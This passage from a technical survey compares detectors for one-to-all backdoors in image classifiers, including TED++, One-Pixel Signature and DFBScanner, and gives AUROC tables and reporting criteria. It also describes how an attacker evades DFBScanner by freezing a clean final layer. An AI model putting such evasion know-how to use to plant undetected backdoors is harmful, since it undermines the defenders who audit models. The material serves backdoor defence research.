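A network with a one-to-all backdoor has to recognize a cat before it can misclassify it as a deer. If its middle layers still represent the picture as a cat, that representation doesn't match the final label. Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) is a detector that measures this mismatch.

The defender runs a set of clean images through the network and stores the activations, the numbers that each layer produces. For a test image with the predicted class c, TED sorts the clean images at each layer ℓ by how close their activations are to those of the test image. The rank is the position of the first clean image that really belongs to class c:

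R_ℓ(x) = min { k : the k-th nearest clean image has the label c }

An ordinary deer usually has another deer among its nearest images, so its rank is low. If a poisoned cat is classified as "deer", and five cats and three dogs are closer to it than the nearest deer, its rank is 9. As *TED-LaST* (2025) describes the method, an image's ranks from all layers form one list, and an outlier detector trained only on lists from clean images flags unusual ones.

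Ranks can mislead when there are few clean images. A poisoned input may lie far from all of them and still get a perfect rank because its nearest neighbor happens to belong to the predicted class. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by estimating at every layer how widely the clean images of a class are spread. If the test image is farther than this from the nearest clean image of its predicted class, it gets the worst possible rank. TED++ then uses principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in a set of numbers, to learn how the ranks of clean images vary across the layers. It flags a test image if these patterns reproduce its ranks poorly.

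Both versions compare each image with the class that the network predicts for it, so neither assumes a single target label. But Le and colleagues didn't test a one-to-all attack. The closest attacks they tested were SSDT and one developed by Tang and colleagues, whose triggers work only on images from certain classes. SSDT's trigger also changes from image to image. The table gives the AUROCs with five clean images per class.

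| Attack and data set | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.686 | 1.000 |
| Tang and colleagues' attack, GTSRB | 0.844 | 0.917 |
| SSDT, CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.998 |
| SSDT, GTSRB | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| SSDT, Tiny ImageNet | 0.756 | 0.792 |

STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC scored at most 0.600 in the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB tests, except for IBD-PSC's 0.834 against Tang and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10. A detector that uses the model's intermediate layers can evidently still detect a backdoor whose effect depends on the input's benign class.

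The test sets were probably small. All the AUROCs of TED and TED++ in the main CIFAR-10 comparison are multiples of 0.0004, the step size that 50 clean and 50 poisoned images would produce. With so few images, chance can easily move an AUROC of 0.95 by 0.02, so the smaller differences between the two versions are little evidence that either is better.

Whether the results carry over to one-to-all attacks depends on where in the network the label changes. If it changes near the output, as in the design Gu and colleagues imagined, the features of a poisoned cat image stay close to those of other cats through most of the layers, and its ranks should stand out. If the network converts cat features into deer features early on, fewer layers will show a mismatch with the deer label.

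The attacker's choice of label rule may also affect detection. Wang and colleagues made their attacks more successful by assigning each group of classes a label that is far from it in the network's representation. They expect a network to learn to turn cats and dogs into trucks more easily than into birds. But a poisoned cat should also have many more clean images closer to it than the nearest truck, which would raise its rank. The rule that makes the attack work best might therefore make it easier for TED++ to detect, but this hasn't been tested.

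*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) includes a one-to-all test of a detector that uses inner layers. Beatrix uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly the features in a layer occur together. For each label it computes a statistic, called RMMD, and then an anomaly index meant to show which labels are infected. The index failed against the one-to-all attack because every label was infected. However, the RMMD values were much larger than those of uninfected labels in a network with a single target, so a defender could still detect the attack by comparing the labels with clean labels from another network.

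### Inspecting the whole network

Model inspection can use the same idea by comparing a suspect network with other networks instead of comparing its classes with each other. The owner can use the result to decide whether an input detector is worthwhile.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, described an early method of this kind. It starts with a black image, changes one pixel at a time through all its possible values, and records the highest probability that each class reaches:

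S_k(i, j) = the maximum over v of p(class k | black image with pixel (i, j) set to v)

The result is one map per class, and the maps of backdoored networks tend to have higher peaks and more variation. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on the maps of 300 clean and 300 backdoored networks. In a test on 100 networks that covered one-to-all attacks, this classifier was right more than 95% of the time. Neural Cleanse and another inspection method, ABS, were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

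The method needs only the class probabilities, but it requires 28 × 28 × 256, or about 200,000, predictions for an MNIST network. It was also less accurate on types of network that were not in its training set, with average accuracy on MNIST between 76.5% and 85.2%.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* introduced DFBScanner in 2026. It reads the weights and biases of a network's final layer, where each class has its own set of weights, without running the network. Training a network to send triggered images to a class tends to alter that class's weights or raise its bias. DFBScanner calculates up to 62 indicators, such as the average weight and the overall size of the weights, and combines them into one score per class. It flags the network if this list of scores is too different from the average list for clean networks of the same type.

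This detector flagged all 120 one-to-all networks in the test, which covered ten kinds of trigger, six architectures and two data sets. On CIFAR-10 networks with a single target label, it caught 90.16% overall and 66% of those with the smallest architecture. It did better on one-to-all attacks, which are harder for STRIP, because they alter the weights of every class. With the same settings, it wrongly flagged 7.14% of clean CIFAR-10 networks and 0.67% of clean GTSRB networks. Inspection took about a millisecond per network on an ordinary processor.

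An attacker can avoid most of this detection by taking the final layer from a clean network and freezing it while training the backdoor into the earlier layers. Detection then fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB, but attack success also fell, by 9.4 and 7.9 percentage points respectively.

A third inspection method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, may be unreliable despite one good result. In Veldanda and colleagues' tests, it gave a 99.9% probability that the one-to-all MNIST network had a backdoor, but only about 50% for each of four face recognition networks with other backdoors, and 0% for a backdoored CIFAR-10 network.

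### The detectors side by side

The table covers the methods with enough detail to compare. The first three judge inputs, and the last two judge whole networks.

| Method | Access to the network | Clean data | Cost | One-to-all result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five metrics, Fu and colleagues | Labels only | 30 images, plus 100 to set the threshold | 1,440 predictions per image | AUROC 0.938; caught 100% at 7.6% false positives (MNIST) | Triggers that cover the whole image |
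| NNoculation, Veldanda and colleagues | All weights | 4,500 images on MNIST | Tens of minutes of retraining, then about 5 hours for the CycleGAN | Attack success from 95.91% to 0%; clean accuracy from 97.76% to 96.21% (MNIST) | Few clean images; attackers who train with noise |
| TED++, Le and colleagues | Activations of the inner layers | 2 to 20 images per class | Distances to the clean images at every layer | No test; AUROC 0.792 to 1.000 on class-dependent attacks with one label | High cost on very deep networks |
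| One-pixel signature, Huang and colleagues | Class probabilities | No images, but up to 600 reference networks | About 200,000 predictions per MNIST network | Right for over 95% of networks | Unfamiliar architectures |
| DFBScanner, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* | Final-layer weights | No images, but reference networks | About 1 millisecond per network | Flagged 120 of 120 networks | A frozen final layer |

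For a defender who sees only labels, the five metrics are the only option in the table with a positive one-to-all result. A defender who has the weights could first inspect the network with DFBScanner, then use NNoculation if the scan raises an alarm. But an attacker who froze the final layer would probably get past that scan, so a clean result isn't a good reason to leave inputs unchecked.

### What an evaluation should report

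The evidence for the two input detectors with a one-to-all result comes from one ordinary MNIST network each, plus one network that the attacker in Veldanda and colleagues' work trained with noise. An input detector's evaluation should report at least the following before anyone claims that it covers one-to-all attacks.

1. The full label rule and the number of triggers. A phrase such as "ten infected labels" could also describe ten triggers with one label each, which STRIP detects easily.
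2. The attack success rate and clean accuracy of every network, with detection results for the inputs on which the attack works. A one-to-all attack that poisons few training images can fail on most inputs, and a detector that "misses" those has missed nothing harmful.
3. The same trigger with a constant label, on the same data and architecture, and several networks for each rule. Without this comparison, a poor result could be due to the trigger and a good one to an easy network.
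4. The AUROC, together with the share of poisoned inputs caught at a false positive rate that the defender can set from clean images alone. The false positive rate on a network without a backdoor belongs here too.
5. At least one data set harder than MNIST, and both a small patch and a trigger that covers the whole image. The five metrics show why: their success on MNIST depends on being able to separate the trigger from the digit.

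Inspection methods need the same information, but about networks instead of inputs. Their evaluations already come closer to this standard in scale. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* tested a special variant of its detector on 700 one-to-all networks, and input detectors have no comparable test. There were five networks for each combination of attack, architecture and data set.
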